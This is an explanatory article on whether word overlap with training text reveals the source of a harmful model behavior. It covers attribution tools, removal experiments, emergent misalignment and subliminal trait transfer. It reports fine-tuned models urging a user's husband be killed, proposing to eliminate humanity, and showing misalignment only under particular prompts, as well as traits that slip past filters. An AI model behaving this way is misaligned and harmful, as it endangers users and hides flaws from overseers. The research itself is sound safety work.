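# Does lexical overlap with training text show where a harmful behavior came from?

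## What it means for a behavior to come from training data

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces what a model does back to the examples it learned from. Its methods score training examples by how much they contribute to an output or a pattern of outputs. When a language model gives dangerous advice, its developer would like to find and remove the responsible text. The quickest way is to search the training text for the model's own words. Researchers call the words or word sequences shared by an output and a training document lexical overlap. A document that overlaps with a harmful answer looks very much like its source, but whether it is depends on what "source" means and how training data changes a model.

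### How training changes a model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The loss measures the size of the mistake and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient lists, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and training moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each example therefore makes many tiny changes to the same weights that all the other examples change, and the finished weights contain no record of which document caused which change.

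Training usually runs in stages, and a harmful behavior could enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often requests paired with model answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data is public at every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A further 100 billion tokens strengthened mathematics, code and general knowledge, and 50 or 100 billion more taught the models to handle long documents. The models then went through fine-tuning, followed by training on preferences between better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

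A model's behavior also depends partly on chance. Some weights start at random values, and the model sees the training examples in a shuffled order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce somewhat different models.

### From harmful answers to a behavior rate

A single harmful answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves, because the model generates its words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. Investigators therefore run a fixed set of prompts many times, have a judge mark each answer, and report the behavior rate, which is the share of answers that show the behavior.

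The best-known example is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent replies. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model 0%. Models trained very similarly on secure code did not show this behavior, so fine-tuning alone did not cause it.

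The rate of misaligned answers depends on how the investigator sets up the test. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, collected ten answers to each of 44 prompts, had a judge model score them from 0 to 9, and counted scores below 3 as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that moving the cutoff on its judge's scale from 50 to 90 changed the absolute rates, but the pattern of change from before to after fine-tuning held across three tasks and four models. A difference between two rates measured in the same way is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone.

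A single overall rate of harmful behavior can also hide changes in specific behaviors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark covering eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, found that deception rose fairly consistently after fine-tuning, while changes in other behaviors varied from model to model. Some documents might make a model more deceptive but less hostile, and an investigator who tracks only the total would miss both changes.

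### The removal effect

With a behavior rate in hand, "this data contributed to the behavior" becomes a claim that an experiment can check. Let D be all the training data, S the set of examples under suspicion, and B the behavior rate of the model that results from training. The removal effect of S is

$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}[B(D \setminus S)] - \mathbb{E}[B(D)]$$

The removal effect of S is the average behavior rate after training without S, minus the average rate after training on all the data, with both averages taken over seeds. A negative effect means S increased the behavior, and a positive one means S reduced it. Some authors subtract in the opposite order, so the sign convention needs checking in every paper.

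Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence in this before-and-after form and say that anyone who uses it must specify the behavior, the change to the data and the training process. Their experiments on a simple image classifier show why the change must be specified. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight, even though the team computed both effects exactly. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) analyzes a further complication in reinforcement learning. A model that learns from its own answers will write different answers once an early example is removed, so the removal also changes the later training data.

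An invented example shows why the averages matter. Suppose that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 answers gives reckless medical advice, and that suspicion falls on 300 forum posts and on 300 answers from an advice column. The developer trains five models on everything, five without the posts and five without the column, each with its own seed. The behavior rates, in percent, are these:

| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
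|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 41 | 47 | 44 | 49 | 44 | 45 |
| Without the forum posts | 40 | 48 | 43 | 45 | 39 | 43 |
| Without the advice column | 30 | 35 | 28 | 33 | 29 | 31 |

The forum posts have a measured removal effect of −2 points. Runs on identical data differ by as much as 9 points, and the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far it tends to stray by chance) is about 2.1 points, so seed noise could easily explain the result. The posts may have a small effect, but five runs on each side are too few to detect it. With only one run on each side, the developer might have gotten 49 with the posts and 39 without them and reported a ten-point fall, or gotten 41 with them and 48 without and concluded that the posts reduced the behavior.

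The advice column, by contrast, has a removal effect of −14 points. The highest rate of harmful behavior among the five models trained without it (35%) is below the lowest rate among the five trained on everything (41%). If the column made no difference, the five lowest rates would all belong to the models trained without it only once in 252 times.

Noise on this scale is realistic. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times on the same harmless data, changing only the seed, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Even repeated tests of the same model gave different scores. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for each condition, combining four initializations with three data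 orders. Many studies lack the resources to do this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset, and acknowledges that its error estimates leave out much of the variation between runs.

Pretraining looks steadier, at least on ordinary measures. *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of pretraining runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found pretraining largely stable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained from different seeds agreed less on rare words than on common ones, and that smaller models that diverged during training never converged again. It is therefore doubtful that a rare harmful behavior is as stable as average performance.

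*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. It reports examples whose removal changes the spread of results a great deal but the mean only modestly. A set of examples whose average removal effect is near zero may still make the behavior more or less predictable across runs.

The main obstacle to measuring influence directly is the amount of computation it takes. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) defined the influence of one example as a difference in probabilities over random training runs. They calculated that getting the standard deviation of each estimate below 0.1 for a dataset of 50,000 examples would take millions of runs. Investigators can retrain without a few suspicious sets but cannot do this for every document, so they use substitutes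 that take less computation.

### Three questions inside one

The question "Where did it come from?" combines three questions that have different answers: which text contains these words, which text supports this statement, and which text changed the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate test for each and illustrates the tests with a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers.

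A word search checks whether an exact string occurs in a document. A search for the moon's diameter would match a travel diary that mentions a drive of 3,475 kilometers, though the diary has nothing to do with the moon. A document supports an answer if the answer follows logically from it, so a page that gives the moon's radius as 1,737.5 kilometers supports the answer without containing the figure. Neither test involves the model. Worledge and colleagues point out that if another model produced the same answer, the same documents would support it, and those documents need not be in anyone's training data.

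Only the question of which text changed the model is about cause, and answering it requires comparing the model with one trained without that text. Suppose the model trained without a certain document answers "at least 3,000 kilometers". The claim has changed, so the document counts as a contributor. If that model instead answers "3,475,000 meters", only the wording has changed, so the document does not count on this test.

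These questions differ even more for harmful behavior. A word search starts from one answer, while a behavior rate describes hundreds of answers that may share no phrase. Much harmful output, such as a threat or reckless encouragement, also makes no factual claim that a document could support.

### Four claims of rising strength

The modest claim is that the text was in the training data. A search can establish this, and it is worth knowing because removing a document that was never in the data cannot change the behavior. But finding the text in the data does not show that it contributed to the behavior.

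A stronger claim is that the text is estimated to have affected the behavior. Influence functions provide this kind of evidence by using gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example. Gradient similarity also provides it, by comparing the update from a training example with the update from the output in question. Both scores are predictions about retraining and may be wrong.

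To show that removing the text changes the behavior, researchers have to remove it and retrain the model, which is called a retraining ablation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) required this step before testing influence scores. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the examples that carried a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction, to verify that the first model had learned the property from those examples. They then tested whether the scores could find those examples.

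The strongest claim of the four is that removing the text changed the behavior more than removing random data of equal size. Any large removal leaves the model with less to learn from, and that alone can change the rate of the behavior. In an image recognition study, Feldman and Zhang found that removing the roughly 32% of a dataset that their models had most clearly memorized lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the quantity of data removed. In the invented example, the advice column's 14 points would mean little if removing 300 random answers had changed the rate by 13.

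The random data must also be a fair comparison. In the image experiments of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the random baseline removed only pictures of the same class as the test picture, which is harder to beat than removing pictures of any class. Paulo and colleagues likewise drew their random sets from a dataset containing only bad career advice. Training on all of it gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate, while removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%. This supports the strongest claim, though the difference is only about five points.

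### Necessary and sufficient sources

Even a well-tested removal effect doesn't settle whether the data is a necessary or sufficient source of the behavior. A set of examples is necessary if the behavior disappears when the model trains without it. It is sufficient if training on it produces the behavior without the other suspected sources. When several sets are each sufficient, no single one is necessary, because the behavior remains when any one of them is removed.

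In the bad-advice experiments, Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the examples pushed the misalignment rate slightly above the level that the full dataset produced. A random 5% is therefore sufficient to cause the misalignment. It is clearly not necessary, because removing a random 20% left the rate almost unchanged, as the remaining examples had much the same effect. So a removal effect near zero does not show that a set of examples is harmless. The examples with the lowest influence scores also produced a misaligned model when the team trained on them alone.

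The kind of source that matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing whether to add a dataset to a new model's training data needs to know if it is enough to cause harm in that model. A developer repairing an existing model needs to find a set of data whose removal makes the behavior go away. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the career advice would not have been enough, because about 40% of the answers were still misaligned without it.

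## Matching a model's words to its training text

A word search is fast and lets a reader see the two matching passages side by side. How much a match proves depends partly on how the search engine picks the passages it displays.

### Finding an exact phrase in trillions of tokens

Reading a whole training set for every query would take far too long, so search engines sort the text in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, do this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For their toy string, "aabaca", the sorted list looks like this:

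| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

Suffixes that begin the same way are next to each other. Four consecutive rows begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times, at positions 6, 1, 2 and 4. To find "ab", the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half where "ab" cannot be, and repeats. About forty of these steps are enough to search a trillion positions.

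Infini-gram does the same with tokens in place of letters. It stores only the positions and the original text, which together take 7 bytes per token. Indexing a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine. Counting a phrase of any length took under 20 milliseconds on average. A later engine, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), uses a compressed index and works on the raw text rather than tokens.

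### How OLMoTrace chooses what to show

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit behind the Olmo models, built OLMoTrace on infini-gram. The tool highlights the parts of a chatbot's answer that appear word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

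For each token of the answer, the program finds the longest run starting there that occurs anywhere in the data. This takes only one lookup, which finds where the entire rest of the answer would belong in the sorted list, since it is almost never in the data itself. One of the two entries next to that place must begin with the longest match. In the toy string, "abba" would fall between "abaca" and "aca". It shares its first two letters with "abaca" and only the first with "aca", so the longest match is "ab".

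The program then discards every run that lies inside a longer one, which leaves the maximal matching spans. A span may not cut a word in half or continue past the end of a sentence, but it need not express a complete thought. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an answer about the singer Celine Dion in which one span is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

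An answer usually contains too many spans to display, so OLMoTrace keeps one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It multiplies together the training-data frequencies of each span's tokens and keeps the spans with the smallest products, which favors long spans and rare words. Six common tokens that each make up 1% of the data give a product of $10^{-12}$. Four rare tokens that each make up 0.001% give $10^{-20}$, so the shorter span ranks higher. The team first tried keeping the longest spans, but that led to less relevant documents. The product measures how rare each token is, not how rare the whole span is, so a legal formula full of unusual words can pass the filter even if thousands of contracts contain it.

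The program fetches up to ten documents for each remaining span, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans and repeated documents, then ranks the documents by how well they fit the user's prompt and the whole answer.

### Scoring documents with BM25

The ranking uses BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight. Several variants exist. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, writes out a common one, in which the score of document D for a query with words $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ is

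$$B(Q,D)=\sum_{i}\mathrm{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TF}(q_i,D)}{\mathrm{TF}(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L_{avg}}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{IDF}(q)=\ln\left(\frac{N-\mathrm{DF}(q)+0.5}{\mathrm{DF}(q)+0.5}+1\right)$$

TF is the number of times the word occurs in the document, DF is the number of documents that contain it, and N is the number of documents in the collection. The IDF term is large for words that few documents contain. The fraction rises with each repetition of a word but never reaches 1, so the tenth occurrence adds much less than the first. The constant $k_1$ sets how quickly the fraction levels off, and $b$ sets how much the formula penalizes documents longer than the average, $L_{avg}$. Typical values are $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$.

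Suppose a model tells a diabetic user to "stop your insulin", and an investigator scores two documents from a collection of 1,000. One is a hospital leaflet that warns patients never to stop their insulin without asking a doctor, and the other is a forum post that tells diabetics to quit the shots. Both have average length, so the bracket after $k_1$ equals 1 and the fraction becomes TF/(TF + 1.5).

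| Word | Documents containing it | IDF | Count in leaflet | Leaflet score | Count in post | Post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 9 | 4.66 | 3 | 3.10 | 1 | 1.86 |
| stop | 100 | 2.30 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| your | 800 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Total | | | | 4.15 | | 1.99 |

The leaflet scores twice as high as the post, although it gives the opposite advice. BM25 ignores word order and the word "never", and it does not match "quit the shots" with "stop your insulin", although they mean the same thing. It is good for finding documents on a subject, which is what its designers wanted. Ai2 also judged its ranking by subject. In a test on 98 conversations, a GPT-4o judge rated about 63% of the top-ranked documents as on topic. The test did not measure whether any of them had influenced the answer.

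### What the makers of OLMoTrace claim

At the launch of *OLMoTrace*, Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, told reporters that it turned "a black box to a glass box", according to the technology news site GeekWire. In its online announcement, the team recommends the tool for fact checking and, more generally, for helping people "understand why LLMs say certain things".

The paper is more careful, warning readers not to treat the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output, or as evidence that the output is true. But it also describes word overlap as a heuristic for finding influential examples, on the grounds that similar text is likely to have influenced the output. Hanna Hajishirzi, who directs language research at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

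Others tend to omit the warning when they describe or adapt the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents OLMoTrace as a way to attribute memorized content. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) applies suffix-array matching directly to harmful behavior and traces alignment failures to what it calls "training-time belief sources", but it acknowledges in its limitations that the causal link between those beliefs and the matching text is unverified.

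### From overlap to origin

An investigator who finds a harmful answer's words in a document, and concludes that the behavior came from there, relies on four premises:

1. The words are in the training data.
2. The model learned from the passage that the search found.
3. That passage taught the model the behavior and not just the phrasing.
4. Without that passage, the behavior would be absent.

If the training data is public, an exact search settles whether a string is in it, but nearly every text contains some match. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared writing by people and by models with ten terabytes of web text. Almost every piece from either group shared a run of 30 characters with that text. Liu, Min and colleagues ran ordinary human documents through infini-gram, after removing near-copies of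 them from the indexed text. At a typical point in a document, the previous six tokens occurred together somewhere in the index. Because human writing also produces short matches, they reveal very little about a model's training.

A search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other programs share. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) made up to 2,000 copies of a recent tweet and replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones,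 so no copy contained a long run of the original. After training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the tweet word for word.

Even when the words are in the training data, the model may have learned them from somewhere else. The document OLMoTrace shows may be one of ten it picked at random from thousands of matches. The model may even have learned the words from writing about the original text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, imagine a developer who removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data. The model would still be trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about the books, so the real text would be more predictable to it than the same text with a different name for the hero.

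A model can also produce a sentence it has never seen because the sentence is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether the next ten tokens it produced matched the original exactly. They matched for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages outside it. Predictability alone could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization.

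Ai2's own showcase example has the same weakness. Anthropic had traced its model Claude's answer to 36 + 59 to a series of internal computations. Ai2 then found the same sum, with its answer, several times in its own training data, and suggested that a model might be repeating it. It could be, but a model that can add would give the same answer. Comparing the model's accuracy on sums that are in its training data and sums that are not would help distinguish the two explanations.

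Overlap is even weaker evidence of where a behavior came from than of where a phrase came from, because the amount of overlap depends heavily on the kind of writing. On harmless prompts, Aerni and colleagues found that between 7% and 15% of a model's text was in matches of at least 50 characters. This share was three to ten times higher for explanatory writing than for creative writing. A harmful tutorial will therefore tend to match more training text than a harmful short story, regardless of where the harmful behavior came from. Some of the matches were distinctive, but others were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

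*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B and found little overlap with the training text. The overlap it did find was mostly in the reasoning around the judgment rather than the judgment itself. The paper treats this as evidence that the model was not reciting memorized verdicts. But a short verdict has few words to match, so the result is partly a consequence of the method. For the same reason, a search would have trouble finding documents that did teach the verdict. Researchers have also passed harmful traits to models through data that contained no matching text.

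Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether a model stops reproducing a passage when the passage is removed from its training text. This is the case most favorable to word matching, because the behavior is the wording itself. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 150,000 such sequences. The team then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training text and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

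Near-copies explained many of these cases. The team checked a few of the surviving sequences at random and found close variants of every one in the data. When they deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1% survived, and those were mostly patterns that a model can continue without memorization, such as counting in Roman numerals. Deletion therefore works on recited text, but often only if it goes well beyond the passage that the search found.

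### How much a match should count

A match is evidence of origin only if true sources match more often than other documents do. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. Suppose 90% of the documents that contributed to a behavior share a distinctive phrase with the model's answers, but so do 80% of the documents on the same subject that did not contribute. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so a match is almost no evidence of origin.

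Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents on the subject are true sources. Nine of those 10 match, and so do 792 of the other 990. The chance that a matching document is a true source is then 9 in 801, or 1.12%, up from 1% before the search. If only 1% of the other documents matched, about 10 would, and the chance would be 9 in 19, or about 47%. The match rate among true sources is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the other documents, which investigators seldom search. In the first case, a failed match is more informative than a match because it halves the chance, to 0.5%.

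Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia figures address the narrower question of whether a passage was in the training data. The model reproduced ten tokens exactly 7.54% of the time for training text and 1.84% of the time for other text, so an exact match multiplies the odds that the passage was in the training data by about four. When they told a chat version of the same model to repeat a passage from the prompt, it succeeded equally often with both kinds of text. The ratio was 1, so a perfect match gave no evidence that the passage was in the training data.

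As a simple control, an investigator can run the same search on harmless answers of similar length that the same model gave to similar prompts. If 85 of 100 harmful answers match the suspected documents and 82 of 100 harmless ones do too, the overlap has little to do with the harm. The investigator can also search documents on the same subject that the model never trained on. If those match as often as the suspected ones, the shared words probably come from the subject. Aerni and colleagues ran a similar comparison with news articles. Articles that models wrote about events before their training cutoff overlapped with the web almost twice as much as articles about later events. Training evidently increased the overlap, but more than half of it remained for events the models could not have read about.

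Cooper and colleagues turn such comparisons into a formal test. They score the suspected passage by how likely the model is to generate it, and score N similar passages that the model cannot have seen. The p-value, which is the chance that an unseen passage would do as well as the suspected one, is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

With 99 unseen passages, none of which scores as high as the suspect, p is 0.01.

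The test depends on finding comparable unseen passages, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is possible for commercial models. Outsiders usually use text from after the training cutoff, which differs in topic and style from earlier text, so a model may treat it differently for reasons unrelated to memorization. Cooper and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the quality of the comparison. A developer with the full training set can build a better control from text of the same period that happened to be left out.

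### Where overlap is strong evidence

Lexical overlap is the strongest evidence of a harmful behavior's origin when the behavior consists of reproducing particular words. In verbatim memorization, a model stores a training passage so thoroughly that it can recite the passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested fourteen books on four commercial models and recovered nearly the full text of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorization varied widely between books and models. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters appeared to have memorized some books entirely, while most models had memorized little of other books. Chance or common phrasing could not explain the recitation of a whole novel.

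Length strongly affects a passage's probability because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Cooper and colleagues compared books with similar text that Llama 3.1 70B had not seen to calculate how probable a 50-token passage had to be to count as memorized. For some books the threshold was as low as $10^{-27}$, which corresponds to an average of about 29% per token. If the model gives each token a 60% chance, the passage has a probability of about $10^{-11}$, far above the threshold. It therefore counts as memorized, although sampling from the model would almost never produce it.

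Even a short match can be convincing evidence of the source when a model leaks private data. A random ten-digit guess has a one in ten billion chance of matching a particular phone number. If a model gives out a private number that was not in the prompt, and the number appears in only one training document, that document is almost certainly the source. The harmful behavior is the disclosure of those digits, so finding where the digits came from also finds where the behavior came from, and removing the document is the obvious remedy.

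Investigators can also create strong evidence in advance by planting a unique string in a text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article and later ranks all one billion possible identifiers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the real identifier, the chance that it ranks in the top k is at most k divided by a billion, so it would reach the top ten by luck at most once in 100 million times. The string must be random, and also meaningless so that no one repeats it elsewhere. Planting such a string in a file of reckless medical advice could show that a model had trained on the file, but not whether the file had made the model's own advice more reckless.

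## Harmful behavior with no matching words in the data

Since 2025, researchers have documented harmful behaviors whose sources in the training data share almost no words with them. This limits the use of word search for ruling files out, because a failed match lowers the chance that a file is a source only if true sources usually match. A developer who keeps every file that shares no words with the harmful answers, and investigates only the rest, would save a great deal of work but could leave a source in the training set.

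### Insecure code and violent advice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The fine-tuned model wrote such code over 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher. The fine-tuned model also suggested that AI should enslave humans. Mew's *AIs behaving badly*, a collection of expert comments, quotes the model telling a user who had had enough of their husband that having him killed "could be a fresh start".

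Suppose an investigator searches for the wording of that reply. The fine-tuning data is code, so the search would match at most a few common words there. In the pretraining data, it would probably find crime novels and reports of murder trials. The model may have learned from such texts what a contract killing is, but GPT-4o had already learned from them when its rate of misaligned answers was 0%, so they cannot explain the change. The search would return thousands of irrelevant documents and miss the 6,000 coding tasks that caused the change. BM25 would do no better, because secure and insecure code are about equally unlike the reply, even though only the insecure code produced it.

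A reader who looks for meaning can still find this kind of data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and trained a model on the mixture. The model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. The researchers had a language model read and score every document. Of the 6,000 documents it scored highest, 5,837 were financial advice, and a model trained on the rest gave no misaligned answers. Removing a random half of the data lowered the rate only to 13.9%.

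The size of the original effect depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues got their 20% on eight questions they had picked for the interesting answers. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training somewhat, they also trained each model on secure code and counted only the extra misalignment from insecure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only 2 of the 12 open models did so with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four large models, also with secure-code controls, and found that insecure code lowered alignment in all of them.

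The amount of training mattered too. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 steps and showed no measurable misalignment, but it became misaligned later in the run. The same file can therefore cause misalignment in one run and not in a shorter one, and searching the file's words could not reveal this difference.

Other narrow datasets have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for models tuned on medical data, 34.5% for financial data and 27.3% for sports data, all measured on prompts about other subjects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the reason such narrow data has such broad effects is still in dispute. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist quoted in Mew's collection, describes a hypothesis that different kinds of bad behavior may rely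 on similar parts of the network, so training one strengthens the others.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data in which a reader would see nothing wrong, whereas a programmer could see that the insecure code was flawed. The effect occurs in distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature* in 2026.

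In their best-known experiment, the team instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, when asked about its favorite animal, the student named the teacher's favorite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. This comparison rules out the possibility that training on numbers makes any model favor owls. Code written by the teacher had the same effect as numbers.

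Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The team trained a student on numbers from a misaligned teacher, after removing numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that a student, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed ending suffering "by eliminating humanity".

A word search for that answer would find nothing in the student's training file, which contains only digits. The file would also pass a keyword filter and a human review. A neutral teacher's numbers would pass the same checks, so passing them is no evidence that a file is safe. A record of which model wrote the file would be more useful. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations examine where data and models came from, as well as how the models behave.

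The effect mainly occurs when teacher and student are the same model underneath, and Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. Suppose both start from the same weights, and let L be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers L, which changes its weights by $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small step toward copying the teacher's output on some input. Let the matrix J record how strongly each output number responds to each weight. The teacher's output has moved by about $J\Delta_T$, so with step size $\eta$ the student's step is

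$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}(J\Delta_T)$$

Multiplying the two steps together weight by weight and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If the teacher's output on that input changed at all, a small enough student step also lowers L. The input affects the result only through J, so it doesn't have to be related to the trait.

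For example, a teacher model with two weights might take a step that raises the first by 1 and the second by 2. If the output on a certain input rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the teacher's output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. To copy that rise, a student with the same starting weights changes them in the proportions 3 and −1. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but multiplying the teacher's changes by the student's and adding the results gives 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. This total is positive, so the student moves slightly toward the trait. In a student with different starting weights, the output on the same input might change by −3 and 1 for each unit of the two weights. Copying the same rise would then give a total of −1 and move that student away from the trait.

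In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah describe an extreme case in which a small image network trained only on random noise still acquired its teacher's ability to recognize handwritten digits, provided the two started from the same weights. But the paper's proof covers only one small training step and doesn't predict how large the effect will be after a real training run.

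In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing two small open models to love an animal worked much like adding a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior toward a trait when added to the model's internal activity. Students trained on numbers the teacher generated developed a similar shift, but students of a neutral teacher did not. Reversing the shift removed more than half of the trait.

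This account helps explain why some traits do not transfer to a student. The team tested 16 animals. For four of them, the vector could not change the model's stated preference, and none of those four preferences transferred. A vector from one model also poorly predicted the numbers a different model wrote, which is consistent with transfer requiring a shared base model.

Subliminal learning also seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it mainly in two small open models. It appeared when they fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights frozen, but not when they trained all the weights. It is unclear whether this applies to the GPT-4.1 results. Nief and colleagues say that OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service, while *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent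 Misalignment* describes the service as training all the weights. If that description is right, LoRA cannot explain the GPT-4.1 results.

The test setting made an even larger difference. Nief and colleagues passed on a preference for wolves to a student model while the student's system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) introduced it as ChatGPT. In one version of the experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under one that introduced it as Qwen. A developer who tested only under the second prompt would have wrongly cleared the data. The effect of training on insecure code can be just as hard to detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data may look aligned until a prompt mentions coding.

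### Traits that survive filtering

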